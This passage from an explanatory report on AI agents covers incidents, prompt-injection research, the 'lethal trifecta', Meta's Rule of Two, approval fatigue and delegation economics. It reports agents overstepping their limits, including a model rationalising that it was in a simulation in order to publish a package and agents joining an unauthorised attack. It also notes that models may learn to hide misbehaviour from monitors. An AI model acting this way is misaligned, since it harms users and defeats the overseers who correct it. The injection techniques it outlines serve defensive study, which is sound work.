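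Anthropic's results partly support the reply. Of the three models in its July report, only the newest stopped after recognising a real target. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident and similar situations. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised.

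Other evidence is less reassuring. When Anthropic reran the internal model from points during its attack, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic found Mythos 5's behaviour the most concerning, even though it was newer than Opus 4.7. A rate of 30% is also far too high for an agent with access to real systems, although Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply elsewhere. And Opus 5, which did better in these simulations, ignored customers' complaints in the vending machine test.

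Another problem with the reply is that an agent can understand a limit and still break it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mostly to the misconfiguration and the false beliefs that resulted from it. After a closer investigation, it concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The agents that called the attack on Hugging Face unauthorised and joined it anyway had also understood the limit.

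Better understanding should therefore help most with missing constraints, such as when a model overlooks that a report might be confidential. It probably helps less when the model has recognised the limit but training has made it keep pursuing a score. Progress will also be hard to verify. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, but warns that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

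## Why does wider access make an agent both more useful and less secure?

An agent can act only through the accounts, data and tools connected to it, so much of the flexibility that developers hope for depends on access. Each connection adds tasks the agent can do and things that can go wrong.

Take an email assistant. Suppose a freelance translator sets one up and grants it one permission at a time.

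| Permission added | What the assistant can now do | What can now go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read emails she pastes in | Summarise a long exchange | It leaves out something important |
| Read the whole inbox | Find last year's contract, notice an unpaid invoice | Private letters and password resets are within its reach, and any stranger can put text in front of it by writing to her |
| Read her calendar and contacts | Suggest times for a meeting | A leak reveals where she is and whom she meets |
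| Sort, archive and delete | Keep the inbox tidy | She never sees a message that mattered |
| Send emails | Answer clients while she works | It sends a private file to the wrong person |
| Open web pages | Look up train times | Anyone who can write on those pages can put text in front of it |
| Pay with her card | Book the train | It spends money she didn't mean to spend |

The most useful tasks need several permissions. To arrange a meeting, the assistant has to read the request, check the calendar and send an answer. But combining permissions also creates risks. For example, the assistant can leak password resets only if it has both access to them and a way to send them, such as email. Seven permissions form 21 pairs, and the translator probably thought about only a few of them.

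The permissions to read the inbox and open web pages also let other people, including attackers, influence what the assistant does. The incidents in the previous section did not require an attacker.

### Instructions and data in the same text

When the assistant opens an email, the harness adds the email to the same text that contains the translator's request. Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent treats that text as an instruction.

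Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that language models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source, because everything reaches them as one sequence of tokens. He coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no equally firm separation. Developers can train them to give outside text less authority, which makes a successful injection less likely but not impossible.

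The assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email, either. "Please send the invoice by Friday" comes from an outsider, but the translator wants her assistant to act on it. So the assistant has to judge whether a request fits what she wants, and an attacker can try to write a request that seems to fit.

An attacker who hijacks the translator's assistant doesn't need her password, because the assistant is already logged in. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions its holder is authorised to take. If the hijacked assistant forwards a contract, the mail server receives an ordinary request from her account.

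### How often do injected instructions succeed?

The security company Gray Swan, with support from AISI and several AI companies, ran a public competition to test how well AI agents resist indirect prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user no hint of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

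Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stresses in its own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that participants hijacked every model at least once. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

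Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition.

Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that attack success rates were falling, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results on a Gray Swan benchmark that continue the trend. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Both models' figures come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5, and Anthropic has an obvious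 interest in the comparison.

If each attempt independently had a 3.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 15 would succeed is 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The reported 20% is much lower, probably because the successes cluster in scenarios where the model is weak. An attacker who has failed ten times is likely to be in a scenario where the model is strong, so further attempts are less likely to succeed.

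Anthropic also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but by the 3/n rule from the section on testing, it is compatible with a weakness in about 2.3% of scenarios, and in more if real attacks differ from the tested ones.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models had learned to reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's task but might still accept small changes to a correct answer, such as a workshop announcement that gives the starting time as 11 a.m. instead of 10. They tested seven models and allowed three attempts per task. On language tasks such as answering questions, attacks that aimed at a wrong but plausible answer succeeded more often than standard attacks against every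 model, by 9 to 36 percentage points. Against one model that Meta had trained to resist injection, the success rate was 3.2% for standard attacks and 36.7% for these. The attacks were written using the correct answer, which a real attacker may not have, although someone sending a workshop announcement would know the starting time.

More training examples don't necessarily close such gaps, because a large collection of attacks can repeat the same one many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a study of small models in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

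Resisting prompt injection can also make an agent less useful. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate was only 8.4%, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an injection was present. That drop may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work.

Attackers' success rate depends on the agent's access as well as its model. VentureBeat compares two of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model could click and type in a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With safeguards, attackers still succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. The two environments differ in more than breadth of access, and Opus 5 has since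 overtaken this model. But Anthropic lists the many actions a browser agent can take as one reason it attracts attackers.

Even a low success rate can let many attacks through if enough arrive. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees with email assistants, and each assistant reads one well-made injection a month. Of the 120,000 injections a year, about 240 would succeed on average at a 0.2% rate, and about 3,720 at 3.1%. Most real attempts are probably cruder than those in the tests, so the true numbers could be far lower, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it to everyone. For this reason, Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, and he calls 95% a failing grade in web security.

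Outsiders can also deceive an agent without planting instructions, as con artists deceive people. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), another language model attempted this kind of deception and succeeded in 11.7% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 34.8% against the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash. These rates aren't comparable with the injection rates, but they suggest that separating instructions from data wouldn't solve the whole problem.

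Schneier thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but a reader of his blog replied that the paper he relied on was about a different kind of attack, and that a new model architecture might be able to separate instructions from data. Until someone builds one, it makes sense to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

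Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to send information out. An attacker can then use that content to tell the agent which data to fetch and where to send it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out.

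The translator has a good reason to want each of the three. The assistant needs access to private data to find her contracts, access to outside content to read her mail, and the ability to send messages to reply for her.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's analysis. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes something or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which can comply in three ways:

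- It reads only mail from trusted senders. The translator then has to deal with every new client herself, and a trusted friend's account could still fall into the wrong hands.
- It has no access to anything sensitive. That is fine for trying it out, but it leaves an assistant that knows nothing about her work.
- It writes only to trusted recipients, or she checks each draft before it goes out. She keeps most of the benefit but loses some of the time she hoped to save.

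For most people, the last option, preventing the agent from sending data out, probably sacrifices the least usefulness, but it is harder than it sounds. As Willison notes, a tool that loads an image or requests a web page can also send data out, so removing the tools meant for sending isn't enough.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. This matters for the refund shop, whose agent reads strangers' emails, has access to customers' orders and pays out money. An attacker could profit from it without stealing any data. Under Meta's rule, the agent shouldn't work unsupervised.

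The rule also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. It could research a client on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the translator's files. An injection it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

Meta says that following the rule doesn't make an agent safe. The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, and it doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. Even without using a tool, an agent could put the wrong starting time in a summary and make the translator miss a meeting with her largest client.

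Users can also complete the combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and Willison worries that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A tool's developer can't check what the other tools allow. Some tools may also be hostile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such threats. The study examined about 542,000 software components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained injected instructions or manipulated tool descriptions, while 16% ran code during installation or loading. These percentages cover only flagged servers, so they don't show how common hostile tools are overall.

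### The bank account and the prepaid card

The trade-off is especially clear with purchases. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an agent connected to someone's bank account to buy things for them could also drain the account. They wrote in 2025 that this concern had kept technology companies from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously. Companies were giving up a feature that customers would presumably have liked.

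That described the market at the time, and developers can still offer part of the benefit. Meta's guidance includes a hypothetical travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. It can make reservations and pay deposits, but a person confirms each one, and it may open only web addresses from trusted sources.

Another way is to reduce what the agent can lose. The translator's assistant could buy her train ticket from a bank account with $30,000 in it or with a prepaid card holding $200, but using the card limits the possible loss to $200. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. To book the train, the assistant needs her travel dates and the card, but not last year's contracts.

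However, least privilege requires someone to know in advance what access a task needs, and developers choose agents for tasks whose steps they can't predict. If the train is cancelled, the assistant may need the client's phone number or enough money for a hotel. A user who wants it to cope with surprises will be tempted to connect everything at the start. She could instead let it ask for more access when it needs it, but then it would interrupt her more often.

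The principle is also harder to enforce at the highest level of autonomy. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers of less autonomous agents control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create openings that its developer didn't foresee. Running that code in a sealed environment restores much of the developer's control, as long as the code can't get around the restrictions.

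### What the assistant has to know

Some privacy losses occur without any attack. Mitchell and colleagues note that for an assistant to be useful, its user may have to reveal where she is going, whom she is meeting and what she is doing, and may also give it access to her contacts and calendar. Connections between her data sources make any breach worse. A calendar entry that reads "Dr Weber, 3 p.m." reveals little by itself, but combined with an email about test results, it can reveal an illness.

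They also argue that an agent will probably need to record and compare its interactions to treat people consistently, which creates a risk of surveillance. The refund agent would have this problem if it kept a history of each customer's claims to treat similar claims alike.

Much of the information an agent can access belongs to other people. A client who writes to the translator asking for more time because of his divorce hasn't agreed to let an AI company's model process that sentence, and may never learn that it did. More drastically, Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved. They don't estimate how often this happens.

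They also see a possible gain for privacy, since an agent can keep a task confidential from everyone except the company that provides the agent. Someone who would hesitate to show her debts to a human assistant might prefer software. But that gain goes to the user, who chose the assistant and can disconnect it, while the people who write to her bear part of the risk without having that choice.

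## What happens to human supervision when agents are meant to need less of it?

The translator could avoid many of these risks by reading every email before her assistant sends it. If writing a reply takes her four minutes and reading the assistant's draft takes one, she saves three minutes per email. But a fluent draft can quote last year's price, and she will notice only if she opens the contract. If a proper check takes three minutes, she saves only one. If she glances at the draft for five seconds, she saves nearly four minutes but hardly checks anything.

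Every approval takes up some of the time that the agent is meant to save, and careful checking may take up all of it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Harder work with less practice

Bainbridge wrote mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both tasks.

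Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. She also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

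Watching is hardly easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people lose effective attention after about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down a reading without taking it in.

At the refund shop, an employee who used to settle 50 requests a day might now see only the five hardest. She will probably do well at first because she remembers thousands of ordinary claims, but her successor won't have that experience. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants whose supervisors had once run them by hand. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

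The comparison has limits, because the employee can think about a strange refund for an hour, while some failures in a nuclear reactor leave only seconds. People who supervise agents also tend to have too much to look at, whereas plant operators had too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a long, fast stream of plans, tool requests and results that users can't realistically follow. It attributes part of the difficulty to one of the main benefits of agents, since users who don't have to specify the steps also don't know which actions to look out for.

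Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They support this with research on older kinds of automation and on chatbots, and with developers' own accounts. It is therefore reasonable to expect supervisors to lose skill, but current agents are too new for anyone to have tracked this over many years. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired people approve whatever output looks confident and is easy to skim, and a company trains its agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to produce more output of that kind.

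### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides detailed evidence on how people supervise agents at work. It combines two sets of records, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. A sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' own systems covers many more uses, but Anthropic could only analyse each call separately. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the records, so nobody could check most of the classifications by hand.

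At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

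Some human involvement appeared in 87% of the tool calls from customers' systems on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The same findings fit two quite different explanations.

| Finding | If people aim their supervision better | If people pay less attention |
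|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval doubles with experience | They have learned which tasks they can leave to the agent | They are tired of prompts |
| Interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns | They watch the work and step in when it matters | They no longer refuse single actions, so interrupting is the only way left to object |
| Involvement is lower on complex tasks | Approving every step is impractical, so they check in other ways | They supervise least where most can go wrong |

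Anthropic favours the explanation in the middle column, but its data on why people interrupt are less clear. Only 32% of interruptions were clearly made to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also presents the increase as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

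Anthropic didn't measure how many mistakes there were to catch, which we would need to know to decide between the explanations. Suppose that 10 in 100 turns go wrong for new users and 20 in 100 for experienced users, because experienced users attempt harder tasks. Even if every interruption catches a mistake, experienced users catch a smaller share of the mistakes (9 out of 20) than new users do (5 out of 10).

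Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. But people may intervene less without supervising worse. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

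Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible. This is reassuring for programming, which accounted for nearly half the calls and where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But the share could be much higher for the shop's agent. If it makes five tool calls per case, and one sends money and another sends an email, 40% of its calls are hard to take back.

### When approval becomes a habit

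Approval fatigue means people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requested actions if 97% were safe. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate with how users respond to plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they are evidently willing to object. But a plan invites suggestions more than a request to run one command does, so attention doesn't fully explain the difference.

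A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

To test attention directly, Anthropic paid a research company to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check. The results below are calculated from its published totals.

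| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, so combining the two would have raised the total from 937 to 943. A distracted person is therefore a poor backup for an automated check, at least for commands like these.

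Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with fatigue. But testers missed about five out of six commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the main reason the overall catch rate was low.

At that rate, prompts take a lot of time for the protection they provide. Suppose a developer spends 15 seconds on each prompt and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. She would spend about 4 hours reading prompts for each danger she caught if she caught them all, and about 31 hours if she caught 13.6% of them.

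The comparison warrants caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in an announcement that the automated check would become the default for many users. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look more closely, but to match the check, she would have to be more than six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as the testers were.

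The check may also do worse on real mistakes than on commands chosen for being clearly dangerous. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in their own work.

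Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Unrequested serious harm was less common with the automated check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), but the comparison covers only sessions that safety systems had flagged, and a model graded them. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in automatic mode, perhaps because those sessions run longer, the percentage falls even though the amount of harm is the same. For example, ten harmful sessions are 6.3% of 160 flagged sessions but only 2.4% of 420. Users also choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

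### Checking without finding the fault

Permission prompts mainly help people stop dangerous actions, but someone also has to judge whether the finished work is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment in 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the tests despite a hidden fault in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

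One task was to calculate how much a customer owed, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault.

Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases their checks were generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

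Programming skill helped participants fix the hidden faults. The share they fixed rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because practice in using the automated system didn't replace skill in the work itself.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but thorough checking also takes time that a busy user may not want to spend.

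A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. The feedback may have helped, but some participants had also begun to expect a trap.

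The tasks were short and artificial, and success ranged from 8% on one hidden fault to 75% on another. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used programming agents. They found four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work and put most of their effort into planning and review. Several broke large tasks into small pieces so that each result would be easier to check.

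Developers found the agent's code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each time the agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts too. One insisted on reading and approving every line, but others skimmed the output, and took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done or passing tests as proof that the code was right. In unfamiliar areas, they simply trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

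Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can inspect everything a fast agent does and still save time. But passing tests misled many participants in the experiment with hidden faults. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large company as the researchers. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, and watching an agent may matter more when it works for hours.

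### Approving plans and answering questions

If people approve single steps without much thought, they could instead make fewer, larger decisions. Suppose 40 customers receive lamps from the same faulty delivery. The shop's agent could propose refunding one lamp for each customer who sends a photograph, and an employee could consider that plan properly once instead of clicking "approve" 40 times. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing all its changes together.

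Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. The agent might refund some customers for both lamps, and an employee who treats the plan as a record of what happened won't find out. The agent also makes most of its discoveries after the plan is written, so a plan is least reliable for the open-ended tasks that suit agents best.

An agent can also stop and ask when it is unsure. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and only 11% to get approval or confirmation before an action.

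An agent that asks questions only when it expects them to matter uses people's attention better than one that asks about everything. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. An agent that is confident but mistaken has no reason to ask. If the shop's agent misreads "one lamp" as "both lamps", it will pay without asking. Questions also wouldn't have helped much with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since many of them already knew that they were going too far. And an agent that asks too often causes the same fatigue that its questions were supposed to prevent.

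### Automated checks and actions that people can undo

An automated check typically compares an agent's proposed action with what the user asked for and blocks actions that look destructive or send data where it shouldn't go. The check doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test it performed equally well however long the session lasted. The version Anthropic tested on its employees' work wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions, so users would rarely have to intervene.

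But this kind of check looks for dangerous actions, and a mistake in ordinary work may not involve any. The code that ignored refunds would pass, and so would an unjustified $45 payment, since paying refunds is the agent's job. The check also missed some dangerous actions because it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

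In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most of its apps, although its published test results are specifically for Claude Code. People using those apps may then see far fewer actions themselves. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working properly, and the same question applies when people rely on a check that has been right for months.

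Advance approval matters less when an action can be reversed. A programming agent can edit files freely if the developer can restore the previous version. The shop could hold each refund overnight so that an employee can cancel it in the morning. That delays the refund by a day but doesn't interrupt the agent.

The employee still has to notice the mistake before the money leaves. A fault in a billing program could go undetected for months, and by then restoring the old version wouldn't recover what customers had wrongly paid. Some actions can't be made reversible at all. If a confidential contract is sent to the wrong client, the translator can't make the client forget it.

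### Keeping people able to supervise

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for the same reason. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break or more training, but they acknowledge that the method also lets employers monitor their staff.

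Bainbridge warned against making an automated system fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Slightly less trust in agents might be good, given how confident people were about faulty code. But if seeing a failure makes people more attentive only on the next task, as the small experiment suggests, planting occasional errors may be more useful for measuring attention than for maintaining it.

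The shop could also check fewer refunds more carefully. Glancing at 400 refunds a week for 20 seconds each takes a little over two hours. In the same time, an employee could spend five minutes on each of 27 refunds chosen at random. If she makes her own decision before looking at the agent's, she stays in practice, and the agent's answer can't influence hers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording one's own view first to prevent that influence.

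By the 3/n rule, one week without a disagreement would only show that the agent is wrong in fewer than about 11% of cases. Ten such weeks would lower that limit to about 1%, as long as the agent and the kinds of request stay the same. Meanwhile, any wrong refunds among the other 373 cases each week would still go out.

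## When does handing over a decision pay, and who answers for the result?

The employee checks 27 refunds a week and leaves the other 373 to the agent. Whether the shop gains depends on how much more information about each case the agent can use than a fixed rule could, and on how far its decisions differ from the ones the shop would make.

Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that Chan and colleagues used to describe AI agents, is about this trade-off. A house seller hires an estate agent for his knowledge of the local market. But the estate agent may prefer a quick sale to a high price, and the seller can't easily tell, because judging his advice takes the knowledge she lacks.

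The theory applies even to software that has no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that designers choose an AI system's goal, so the designers and the system seem to be cooperating. Conflict arises because the system pursues the written goal, which differs from what the designers want.

### A simple model with a cap

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the economic theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis. In models of this kind, the principal can't pay the agent for choosing well and can only decide which actions to permit. Melumad and Shibano later studied disagreements that vary from case to case. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) found that permitting a single unbroken range of actions is best for the principal if the two sides' preferences are similar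 enough.

The simplest version fits the refund shop. Suppose the right refund for a damaged lamp is a share θ of its price, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the shop pays a share a, its loss is the squared error, (a − θ)², so one large mistake causes more loss than several small ones that add up to the same size.

If the shop doesn't look at the damage, it does best by always refunding half the price. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

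An agent that looks at the photograph knows θ, but suppose it always overpays by b. Its loss is then b² in every case, so letting it decide freely beats the fixed refund as long as b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.289. The shop can therefore tolerate an agent that overpays by more than a quarter of the price every time, because the fixed refund ignores the damage and has a larger average loss.

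At b = 0.4, the free agent costs 0.16, almost twice as much as the fixed refund. But the shop can also let the agent choose and forbid anything above a cap c. The agent then overpays by b when θ is below c − b and pays exactly c in all other cases. Averaging over both groups gives:

loss = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3

The loss is smallest when the cap c is 1 − b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³. For b = 0.4, the best cap is 0.6 and the loss is about 0.075.

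| Overpayment b | Loss with a free agent | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Loss with a fixed refund of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

So a limit can make delegation worthwhile when the agent would be too unreliable without one. But at b = 0.4, the saving over the fixed refund is only about 10%, which may not cover the cost of running the agent. The agent also has little influence, since it pays exactly 0.6 in 80% of cases. Most of the saving comes from those cases, because the agent picks out the least damaged lamps and pays less for them, so the shop can pay 0.6 rather than 0.5 for the rest. A completely ruined lamp still gets only 0.6, although both the shop and the agent would prefer to pay more.

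Once b reaches 0.5, a cap no longer helps. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that the principal can still gain by linking several decisions, however large the disagreement. Suppose the agent has to split the price of one lamp between refunds for two damaged ones. It is biased towards overpaying on both by the same amount, but the fixed total prevents this. Since it has no reason to favour either lamp, it gets the difference between the two refunds exactly right. The average loss falls to 1/24 per lamp, half that of the fixed refund, whatever the value of b. A fixed budget could therefore be a better limit than a cap on each payment, although a customer might reasonably object that her refund shouldn't depend on the damage to someone else's lamp.

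All these results require the agent's choices to depend on the case. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) finds that limiting an agent to a range doesn't help if it wants the same outcome whatever the facts. For example, an agent that clears its queue by paying every customer as much as possible would pay the cap every time, which the shop could do with one line of code.

### Where AI agents don't fit the model

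The model assumes that the shop knows b, but nobody can look up how far a new agent's judgement differs from the shop's. If the shop expects b = 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but b is really 0.4, its loss is about 0.102, which is more than it would lose with the fixed refund. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets the cap at 0.6 for an agent with b = 0.1, its loss is only about 0.027. In this example, setting the limit too tight causes a smaller loss than setting it too loose, which is a reason to start a new agent with tight limits and loosen them as evidence comes in.

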